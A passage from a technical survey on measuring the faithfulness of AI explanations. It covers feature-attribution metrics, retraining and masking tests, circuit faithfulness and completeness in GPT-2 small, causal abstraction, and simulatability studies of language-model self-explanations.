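| (0, 0, 0.3) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), the Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Each attribution has zero error for one kind of deletion. The middle row has zero error when words are deleted in pairs, even though it assigns 0 to "funny", which always adds 0.3. When all three words are deleted together, any attribution that sums to 0.9 has zero error, including one that assigns the whole 0.9 to "funny".

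Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a given distribution of perturbations, the attribution with the least infidelity is in effect a least-squares fit,

$$\phi^{*} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,I\,(s(x) - s(x - I))\,\big],$$

provided that the inverse exists. With perturbations that shrink towards zero, one input at a time, the best attribution becomes the gradient. With the removal of one whole input at a time, it gives the effect of leaving that input out. A particular weighting over all subsets, heaviest on the very small and very large ones, gives the Shapley values. Yeh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it puts many existing methods into one framework and lets researchers design new ones. But it also means that whoever chooses the perturbation has largely chosen which method will win. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified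 Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, conclude that a metric can fairly judge an attribution method only if the two have compatible goals. A gradient describes sensitivity to small changes, for example, and it is no defect that gradients don't add up to the model's output.

The choice can matter to the person who receives the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a loan applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the model's risk score by 4, although neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had misreported the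 applicant's credit use, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. Measuring the effect of removing each factor separately would fix this case, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, as with A and B. Removing just one then has no effect, so the applicant would hear about neither.

A related measure drops the requirement that the numbers be right and asks only that they rise and fall with the effects. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define the faithfulness of an attribution as the correlation

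$$\operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

over all sets $S$ of $n$ inputs, where inputs in $S$ take a neutral baseline value. Yeh and colleagues, who credit an earlier correlation of this kind to Ancona and colleagues, had moved to squared error partly because it is easier to optimize and allows more kinds of perturbation.

In the film example, the result depends heavily on $n$. The attribution (0, 0, 0.3) has a correlation of 1 when words are removed one at a time. When they are removed in pairs, its sums are 0 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C, while the drops are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the correlation is −1. The correlation is undefined for the Shapley values, because their sums are the same for every set of a given size. In their experiments, Bhatt and colleagues fix one value of $n$ and estimate the correlation from a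 random sample of sets, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. The problem is extreme with three words, but even on longer inputs a single correlation is not very informative unless the evaluator reports $n$ and the baseline.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures of faithfulness can disagree even about ordinary models. They construct a score with four inputs that never falls when an input is added, and three attributions of the same output. One attribution has the lowest infidelity, another the smallest sufficiency gap, and the third the highest comprehensiveness. Empirical studies have found that faithfulness measures disagree about real models too.

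### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these measures assume that the model responds sensibly to an input with parts missing, and this is their most disputed assumption. Models usually train on complete texts and images, so an input with parts removed is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. If the score falls when a word is removed, the word may have mattered, or the model may just respond badly to incomplete inputs. Suppose the film classifier takes 0.2 off the score of any review with a gap in it. The comprehensiveness of {A} would rise from 0 to 0.2, and "superb" would seem to matter in a review where it makes no difference.

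Wang and Wang masked the pixels of photographs in order of importance and measured how quickly an image classifier's performance fell. It fell faster with a random order than with the order from GradCAM, a common method for highlighting the regions behind a classification. Taken at face value, this means that random scores identify the important pixels better than an attribution computed from the model. The difference is probably because GradCAM marks a compact area, while random masking damages the whole picture at once. The result shows that a steep drop in performance is weak evidence that the masked pixels were the important ones, though it doesn't prove that GradCAM is faithful.

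Hase, Xie and Bansal develop the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They argue that altered inputs should stay within the training distribution, and base the argument on Jacovi and Goldberg's point that readers bring expectations to an explanation. Someone who reads a highlight expects to learn how the model treats ordinary reviews. The drop in the score after deletion is a fact about the model, since the model has a definite output for every input, even a damaged one. But the drop may reflect how the model extrapolates to texts it was never meant to handle, which isn't what the reader wanted to know.

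One response is to fill the gap with a neutral replacement. Bhatt and colleagues list several candidates, including a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, the average of the training data, and a replacement produced by a generative model. *GANMEX* (2020) uses such a model to supply a baseline from a competing class. Realistic replacements keep the altered input closer to real data, but the test then measures how much it matters that the input has the original feature rather than the replacement. The result therefore depends on the replacement and, if a second model supplied it, on that model.

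### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), uses the attribution method being tested to rank the parts of every input in a dataset, then removes a fixed share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. It then trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because training is partly random, they repeat it five times for each method and share. The new model has trained on inputs with the same kind of gaps, so a fall in accuracy can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. On artificial data with known useful features, accuracy stayed level until the procedure began to remove those features, once 75% of the features were gone.

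*GANMEX* points out that AOPC measures a particular model, while ROAR retrains and therefore measures a series of new models, which indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose that "superb" and "wonderful" nearly always occur together and that the original classifier, unlike the one above, uses only "superb". An attribution that names "superb" is then correct. But if ROAR deletes "superb" from every review, the new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct attribution scores poorly. An attribution that names both words would score better, even though it is wrong about the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, the score may not drop until all of them are removed.

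Retraining can also let the model recover information that removing the pixels was meant to delete. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an accurate attribution picks out exactly the pixels that show a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole. Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations leak the label in a similar way. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR and the related benchmark ROAD have a persistent "blurriness bias", so scores depend partly on how smooth an attribution map is.

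ROAR can help show which parts of the data carry information about the label. It can't determine whether an attribution is true of an already trained model that someone plans to use, because the final measurement doesn't use that model.

### Training on the inputs used in the test

Another way to make damaged inputs familiar to a model is to include them in training from the start. In *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) masked random tokens while fine-tuning language models for a task. To test an attribution afterwards, the evaluator masks the tokens it marks as important and sees how the prediction changes. Madsen found that the faithfulness of an attribution method depended on the model and the task when models were fine-tuned without this masking. When the same base model was fine-tuned with it, the same methods gave consistently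 faithful explanations on the same datasets.

That improvement may mean that the earlier tests misjudged good attributions because the models responded erratically to missing words, or that the new training produced models that are easier to describe word by word. Madsen's comparison supports using masked training to get models whose explanations pass the test, but it doesn't show which of the earlier results were wrong.

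Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended the approach from fine-tuning to the whole of training and built a definition of faithfulness around it. An attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it meets two conditions. The condition they call agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention in the family:

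$$\big|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y\big| \le \xi.$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for the output $y$, $\Delta\ell_y$ is the change the intervention causes, and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$ is the change the attribution implies before the model is run on the altered input. Validity, the other condition, requires that the model was trained on such interventions or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. Deleting words from an ordinary model's input fails this condition, regardless of the scores.

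Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for masks because of how it learns. It is a diffusion language model, which trains by reconstructing texts in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, has been replaced by a mask. To find the importance of token $i$, the evaluator masks it and records the change,

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

In its developers' own comparison, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. If that result holds up, training a model for its own test does not have to make it much less capable.

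Under this definition, evaluators still choose the perturbation, but they have to state it. If the film classifier had been trained on masked reviews and kept the same scores, the attribution (0, 0, 0.3) would be faithful for single masks, where it is exactly right, but not for a family of interventions that includes masking A and B together, where it is wrong by 0.6. Agreement on single masks is automatic because $\alpha_i$ is the measured change, so the condition tests the attribution only when the family includes interventions that weren't used to compute it.

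Training on masks also changes what it means for a word to be missing. Madsen and colleagues describe the mask as a trained representation of "no information at this position". A model that has learned to reconstruct hidden words may infer from "wonderful" that the hidden word was probably "superb" or similar. The test then measures how much the model gains from seeing the word, whereas a reader might want to know what the model would have done if the reviewer had never written it. In the review "not bad", masking "not" still shows the model that some word comes before "bad", while deleting "not" leaves only "bad".

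Training with masking may also change which inputs the model uses. Because "superb" is often masked during training, a classifier that relied only on that word may learn to use "wonderful" as a substitute. Its comprehensiveness for {A} could fall from 0.6 to 0, and both measurements would be accurate because they describe different models. Someone who needs to explain a decision by a model already in use therefore can't use the result from a version trained with masking. They would have to deploy that version instead, or test the original on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

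## Faithfulness as an internal circuit that reproduces the output

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also run ablation tests, but they ablate parts of the network instead of the input, to test whether a circuit is faithful. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on a task unchanged. This is like sufficiency for inputs, with components of the network in place of words. Hanna and colleagues consider faithfulness the justification for studying circuits. Researchers study the circuit in place of the whole model, so if the two behave differently, conclusions about the circuit may not hold for the model.

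### A circuit for choosing a name

The most studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's logit, or raw score, for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

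Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information from one position in the text to another. By their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains "negative name movers", which make the right name less likely.

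Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by switching off the other heads. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average preserves the information that a name should come next, but not which name. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on its usual value.

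Let $M$ be the whole model and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's 3.56. But they ablated only attention heads. They left the MLPs running, which are the layers that process each position separately, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the score of 26 heads with the help of every MLP.

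### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still omit parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough, much as either "superb" or "wonderful" was enough for the film classifier. If the model scores 3.5 and $C_1$ alone also scores 3.5, then $C_1$ is perfectly faithful but only half of the mechanism. Their completeness criterion removes the same components from the circuit and from the model, and requires the two to remain similar:

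$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

With $K = C_1$, nothing is left of the circuit, while the model still scores 3.5 using $C_2$.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

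Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including components that do nothing. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there must be some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. Removing part of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ is intact, but it destroys the behaviour once $C_2$ is gone.

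Every head in the circuit had some effect, though for some heads it was only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit did worse on completeness. The gaps were small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads, but when they searched for the worst case, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit is therefore not complete by their own definition. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so anyone who looked at faithfulness alone would have preferred it, even though it was easier to prove incomplete.

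A circuit has exponentially many subsets, so some later work tests only one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness by how much performance remains after ablating the whole circuit, which means setting $K = C$. Even this test reveals some redundancy. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), 14 of the 16 circuits, each with 20 neurons, had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but for 5 of the 16, ablating the circuit left more than a fifth of the predicted word's probability.

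### The normalised score

To compare tasks with different scales, researchers usually report the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers. With $m$ for the performance measure and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, the score is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 80\%$. Dividing 3.3 by 4.0, as in the 87% above, would give a higher score of 82.5%, because it counts the fully ablated model's 0.5 as part of the circuit's contribution.

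The score depends on $m(\varnothing)$, the fully ablated model's result. Suppose the ablation inserts activations (internal values) from a sentence where the right answer is "John", so that $m(\varnothing)$ is −4.0. A circuit that still reached 3.3 would then score $7.3/8.0$, or 91%. A mismatched baseline can also inflate the score. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates all attention heads and MLP neurons for the baseline but leaves the heads and the early layers intact when testing the circuit, so even an empty circuit could score above zero.

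A score can exceed 100% if the circuit leaves out components that hold the model back, such as the negative name movers. Whether that is good depends on the purpose. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, note that "faithfulness" has been used both for finding components that improve performance and for finding every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. They split it into two measures, each taken over circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's edges (the connections between components):

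$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A circuit that scores 110% improves the first and worsens the second. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly giving a harmful component high importance, because that component then enters even the small circuits and lowers their scores.

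Averages can also hide errors. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 4.0 on each of two sentences, and the circuit has 6.0 on one and 2.0 on the other. The circuit's average is also 4.0, so it looks perfectly faithful even though it is off by 50% on each sentence. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports this problem in the name-choosing circuit. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

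The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is computed. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then computed a percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they computed a percentage for each sentence and then averaged. If the model's differences on two sentences are 8.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 6.0 and 1.0, the first method gives $7.0/8.5$, or 82%, and the second gives the average of 75% and 200%, which is 137.5%. When the model barely prefers the right name, the percentage for that sentence has a tiny denominator, which probably explains the extreme outliers.

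### Changing the ablation

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then kept the name-choosing circuit fixed and varied the test.

| Choice | Test by Wang and colleagues | Alternative | Effect of the alternative on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Nodes (whole heads) | Edges (single connections) | Substantially higher |
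| Replacement value | Mean over sentences with three names | Value from one such sentence ("resample ablation") | Lower, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges |
| Token positions | Those specified by the circuit | Every position | Lower |

Suppose a head in the circuit sends its output to ten other heads in the circuit, but the researchers' diagram shows only two of these connections. Node ablation leaves all ten intact, while edge ablation cuts the eight that are not in the diagram. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. The test that best matches their hypothesis ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions, and it gave a median score well over 100%. On a typical sentence, then, the circuit they specified favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so it omits something that weakens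 this preference in the full model.

The replacement value matters because it can add information as well as remove it. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced everything in the model with mean values, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those values pointed to the other sport.

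They also examined a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a written program rather than trained, so its algorithm was known. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this network matters only because it carries the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Because the positions are the same in every text, resample ablation leaves the information intact, and the circuit can omit the edge. Conmy and colleagues (2023) had treated the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct one. Three automatic search methods failed to recover that circuit, but all three perfectly recovered the one required under resample ablation.

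Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine the best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name is due, and mean ablation if they only want to know how the model selects between the names. If so, scores from different ablation methods needn't contradict each other, but readers need to know which method was used to tell what the circuit is supposed to do. The choice of what to ablate is less open, because researchers who claim that particular edges matter should ablate edges.

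The same dependence affects comparisons between search methods. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests circuits by ablating with values from altered inputs. On GPT-2 small's name-choosing task, one method had a CMD of 0.03 when it searched with the same kind of ablation and 0.29 when it searched with mean ablation. Lower is better, and random circuits scored 0.75.

Ranking circuits by faithfulness can be unreliable even when researchers use the same type of ablation throughout. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing reference circuits, and finds that the more faithful one can perform much worse on new examples. On the name-choosing task, one kind of misranking occurred in 33.9% of cases under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation. However, researchers often avoid zero ablation because it pushes the model into unfamiliar states.

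### Whether the description is true

Even a perfect score would only show that the right components are in the circuit. Wang and colleagues also describe what each head does, and the score would be the same if they had assigned those roles to the wrong heads. They therefore tested the roles separately. For example, they checked whether a name mover's output promotes the name the head attends to. It did so more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. In their account, the model relies on detecting duplicate names, so repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence with a second "Mary" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. This prediction could have failed, though they admit that someone could have thought of it without knowing the circuit.

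Causal abstraction makes such tests systematic. Researchers write down a hypothesis as a simple algorithm with named variables, match each variable to part of the network, and check that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The hypothesis is that the model stores a "carry the one" variable, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. An interchange intervention runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32. Neither sum equals 32, so the model could not have got that answer by copying one of the two results.

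For pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $c$, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share on which algorithm and network agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[A_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network, $X$ the variable and $\Pi$ the part of the network matched to it. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses "faithfulness" both for this match with an algorithm's internal variable and for reproducing an output. In Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one search method reached at best 65% for the carry variable, compared with 99% for the answer to multiple-choice science questions. The lower score only partly supports the carry hypothesis, though a better search might still find the variable.

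But IIA can be high because the function used to match the network to the algorithm does the computation attributed to the network. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an invertible function, the alignment map, to translate the network's internal state into coordinates that correspond to the algorithm's variables. They then change one coordinate and translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Roughly, as long as the internal state still distinguishes every input, a complicated enough map can identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer and select an internal state that makes the network give that answer.

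Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which cannot do the name-choosing task, and still reached an IIA of 100% on it. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model had been fully trained. Restricting the test to linear maps thus makes it informative, but only if networks store the relevant variables linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on unseen inputs. This limitation applies less to the results on random models, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples they had kept out of training.

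### Several faithful circuits in one network

Two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, as the sorting algorithms showed, and a single model can have several circuits that pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possibility. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the outputs perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of about 536 ways to label the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching one or the other to the network with perfect IIA.

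XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language task with thousands of varied sentences might rule out more explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but larger networks had more, and the final layers of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Circuits did not have to be complete or minimal to be counted, so some may differ only by an idle neuron. Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. Finding one would still not show which algorithm the network uses, because both candidate algorithms matched the network perfectly.

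Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's outputs could use any explanation that allows it. But a researcher who claims that the network computes XOR by one algorithm rather than another needs evidence against the other, and a perfect score for the first does not provide it. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) raise a similar problem with published work. They audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its results would identify a cause, though the papers often presented measures such as faithfulness as causal support.

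Overlap with a published circuit is an unreliable guide to whether a new circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for naming the country of a capital and for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). Of all the nodes in either circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. Published circuits may also be wrong or incomplete.

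Comparing a circuit with random ones avoids that problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. This shows that not just any set of that size would do as well, but it doesn't show that the circuit is unique, because a second circuit with different edges would also beat the random sets.

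## Faithfulness as help in predicting the model on other inputs

Ablating a network's components requires access to its internals, but someone who can only question the model and read its explanations can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader, even though the new answer is correct.

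Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that users mainly want explanations to help them understand how a model behaves on inputs like the one in front of them. If an explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, anyone who has read it should predict the model's answers on related inputs better than someone who hasn't. Mayne and colleagues measure faithfulness by the size of this improvement. They liken self-explanations to LIME's local surrogates, but a self-explanation is written in prose and can't be run as a program, so a person or another language model has to read it and work out what it implies.

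### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two tests of this kind, as Hase and Bansal recount in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. A model is "simulatable" if people can make such predictions correctly.

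Forward simulation is trivial if the explanation contains the answer. LIME displays the probability that its surrogate predicts, so a participant can copy it. A self-explanation that ends with "so the review is positive" has the same effect. Researchers call this leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues proposed correcting for it by separating the explanations that give the answer away from those that don't, measuring how much the explanations improve predictions in each group, and giving the two groups equal weight. This limits how much a method can gain by restating the answer.

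Hase and Bansal instead avoided leakage by testing people on inputs other than those explained. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and compared five kinds of explanation on two tasks. One task was classifying sentences from film reviews, and the other was predicting from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants predicted the model's outputs on the same items twice, first without explanations and then with them. The model was right on half of the items, so participants could not do well by always giving the true answer. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations, although seeing the items a second time might also have helped.

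Explanations produced a statistically significant improvement in only two cases. On the census records, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. In the counterfactual tests, a method that compares the input to a similar known case raised it by 9.5 points from 63%. Hase and Bansal urge caution because the margins of error were around 10 points either way, and with so many comparisons, one or two significant results could be due to chance.

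Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's decision. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that the chance of a correct prediction changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points when an explanation was rated 5 out of 7 rather than 4.

An explanation can be true without helping to predict the model's output on another input. In one example, a model classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for rules under which the prediction almost always holds, gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition. The sentence was then altered by replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and changing two other words, and the model classified the new version as negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions of this output were correct.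 Anchor's rule might have been accurate for every sentence containing "bittersweet", but it did not apply to sentences without that word.

### Generality and precision

Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write themselves. They measure two properties. Let $C^*$ be the set of altered questions for which a reader can infer an answer from the explanation, $h(x')$ the answer the reader infers for the question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Then

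$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}[\,h(x') = o_{x'}\,], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\big[\alpha(x',x'')\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the similarity of two different questions in $C^*$. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has implications for a wider variety of questions. It is also less likely to be precise, if the model goes on to answer that many people eat chicken.

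For each explanation, a language model wrote up to ten related questions. Annotators then judged whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically entailed an answer to each new question. If it didn't, they left the question out. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, precision was between 77% and 84%. On the other task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 stood in for the annotators, and precision was between 85% and 93%.

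Precision depends on what the explanation says. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they measured precision only with the explanation present. On yes/no questions, a reader who saw only the original answer would also predict many of the model's other answers correctly, so a precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed.

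Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations' plausibility, meaning their factual correctness and logical coherence. Across four explanations of the same answer, plausibility had a correlation of only 0.012 with precision. One annotator's plausibility ratings correlated with another's at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues reject the idea that noisy annotation explains the result. Each precision score depended on only a handful of questions, which would also weaken any correlation, but a strong relationship would probably still have been visible. The result is a reason not to expect that training models to write explanations people approve of will make those explanations more useful for predicting the model.

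Precision and generality are harder to measure when the output is a whole text. If a reader is told that a summary will mention the key event, they can't predict the summary's wording, but they can predict that a summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore split each explanation into small units of information. They use only altered inputs to which all the relevant units apply, and define precision as the share of predicted units that appear in the new output.

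In their human evaluation, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical result is less certain because GPT-4 Turbo split the medical explanations into units correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for the summaries. The tasks also differ in how easily a new detail changes the right answer. Someone with chest pain during exercise might get advice to warm up properly, but if they add that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it. An explanation that the summary will mention the key event would fit almost any summary, so its high precision may not mean that a reader has learned much about this particular model.

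### Changing the questions and the reader

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) returned to comparing predictions made with and without an explanation. They also varied how they produced the altered questions. Language models wrote some of them, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, while others followed fixed rules, such as replacing a key term with a related one, changing "all" to "some", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption in the question.

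When language models made the predictions, explanations increased accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker predictor and 0.15 for a stronger one. The best recipe also depended on the predictor. Replacing a term often produced the largest gains for the weaker one, while changing quantifiers was among the best for the stronger one. The stronger predictor had little room to improve on questions with added background facts, because it already did relatively well on them without an explanation. The same explanations can therefore seem more or less useful depending on who reads them and which questions are used to test them.

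The results for people were much weaker. Hong and Roth tested 28 participants on explanations by GPT-4, and overall accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct predictions in 700. Accuracy fell slightly on questions written by GPT-3.5 and didn't change on those written by Llama 3.3. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, which is too strong for these numbers. Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred, wrongly, that the model would consider police work dangerous.

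Language models may also be poor substitutes for human readers. On questions both answered, the language model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with annotators about as well as annotators agreed with each other, but those annotators were judging what an explanation entails, a narrower task than predicting what a model will answer.

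### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, and unlike Hong and Roth they present their measure as one of faithfulness. The model under test receives a question, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and produces an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient and predicts how the first model will answer. It does this once knowing only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain is

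$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%. They remove 9 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is $0.09/0.30 = 30\%$. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by $1 - A_0$ accounts for the fact that a predictor already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points.

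The questions come from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The first six are tables of records. For these, Mayne and colleagues sorted numerical features such as age into bands and paired each record with others from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. For the moral dilemmas, they generated pairs with the same kinds of characters in different numbers. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors.

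The experiments, run in January 2026, covered 18 language models that were current at the time. All 18 had a positive gain, from 11.0% to 36.5%.

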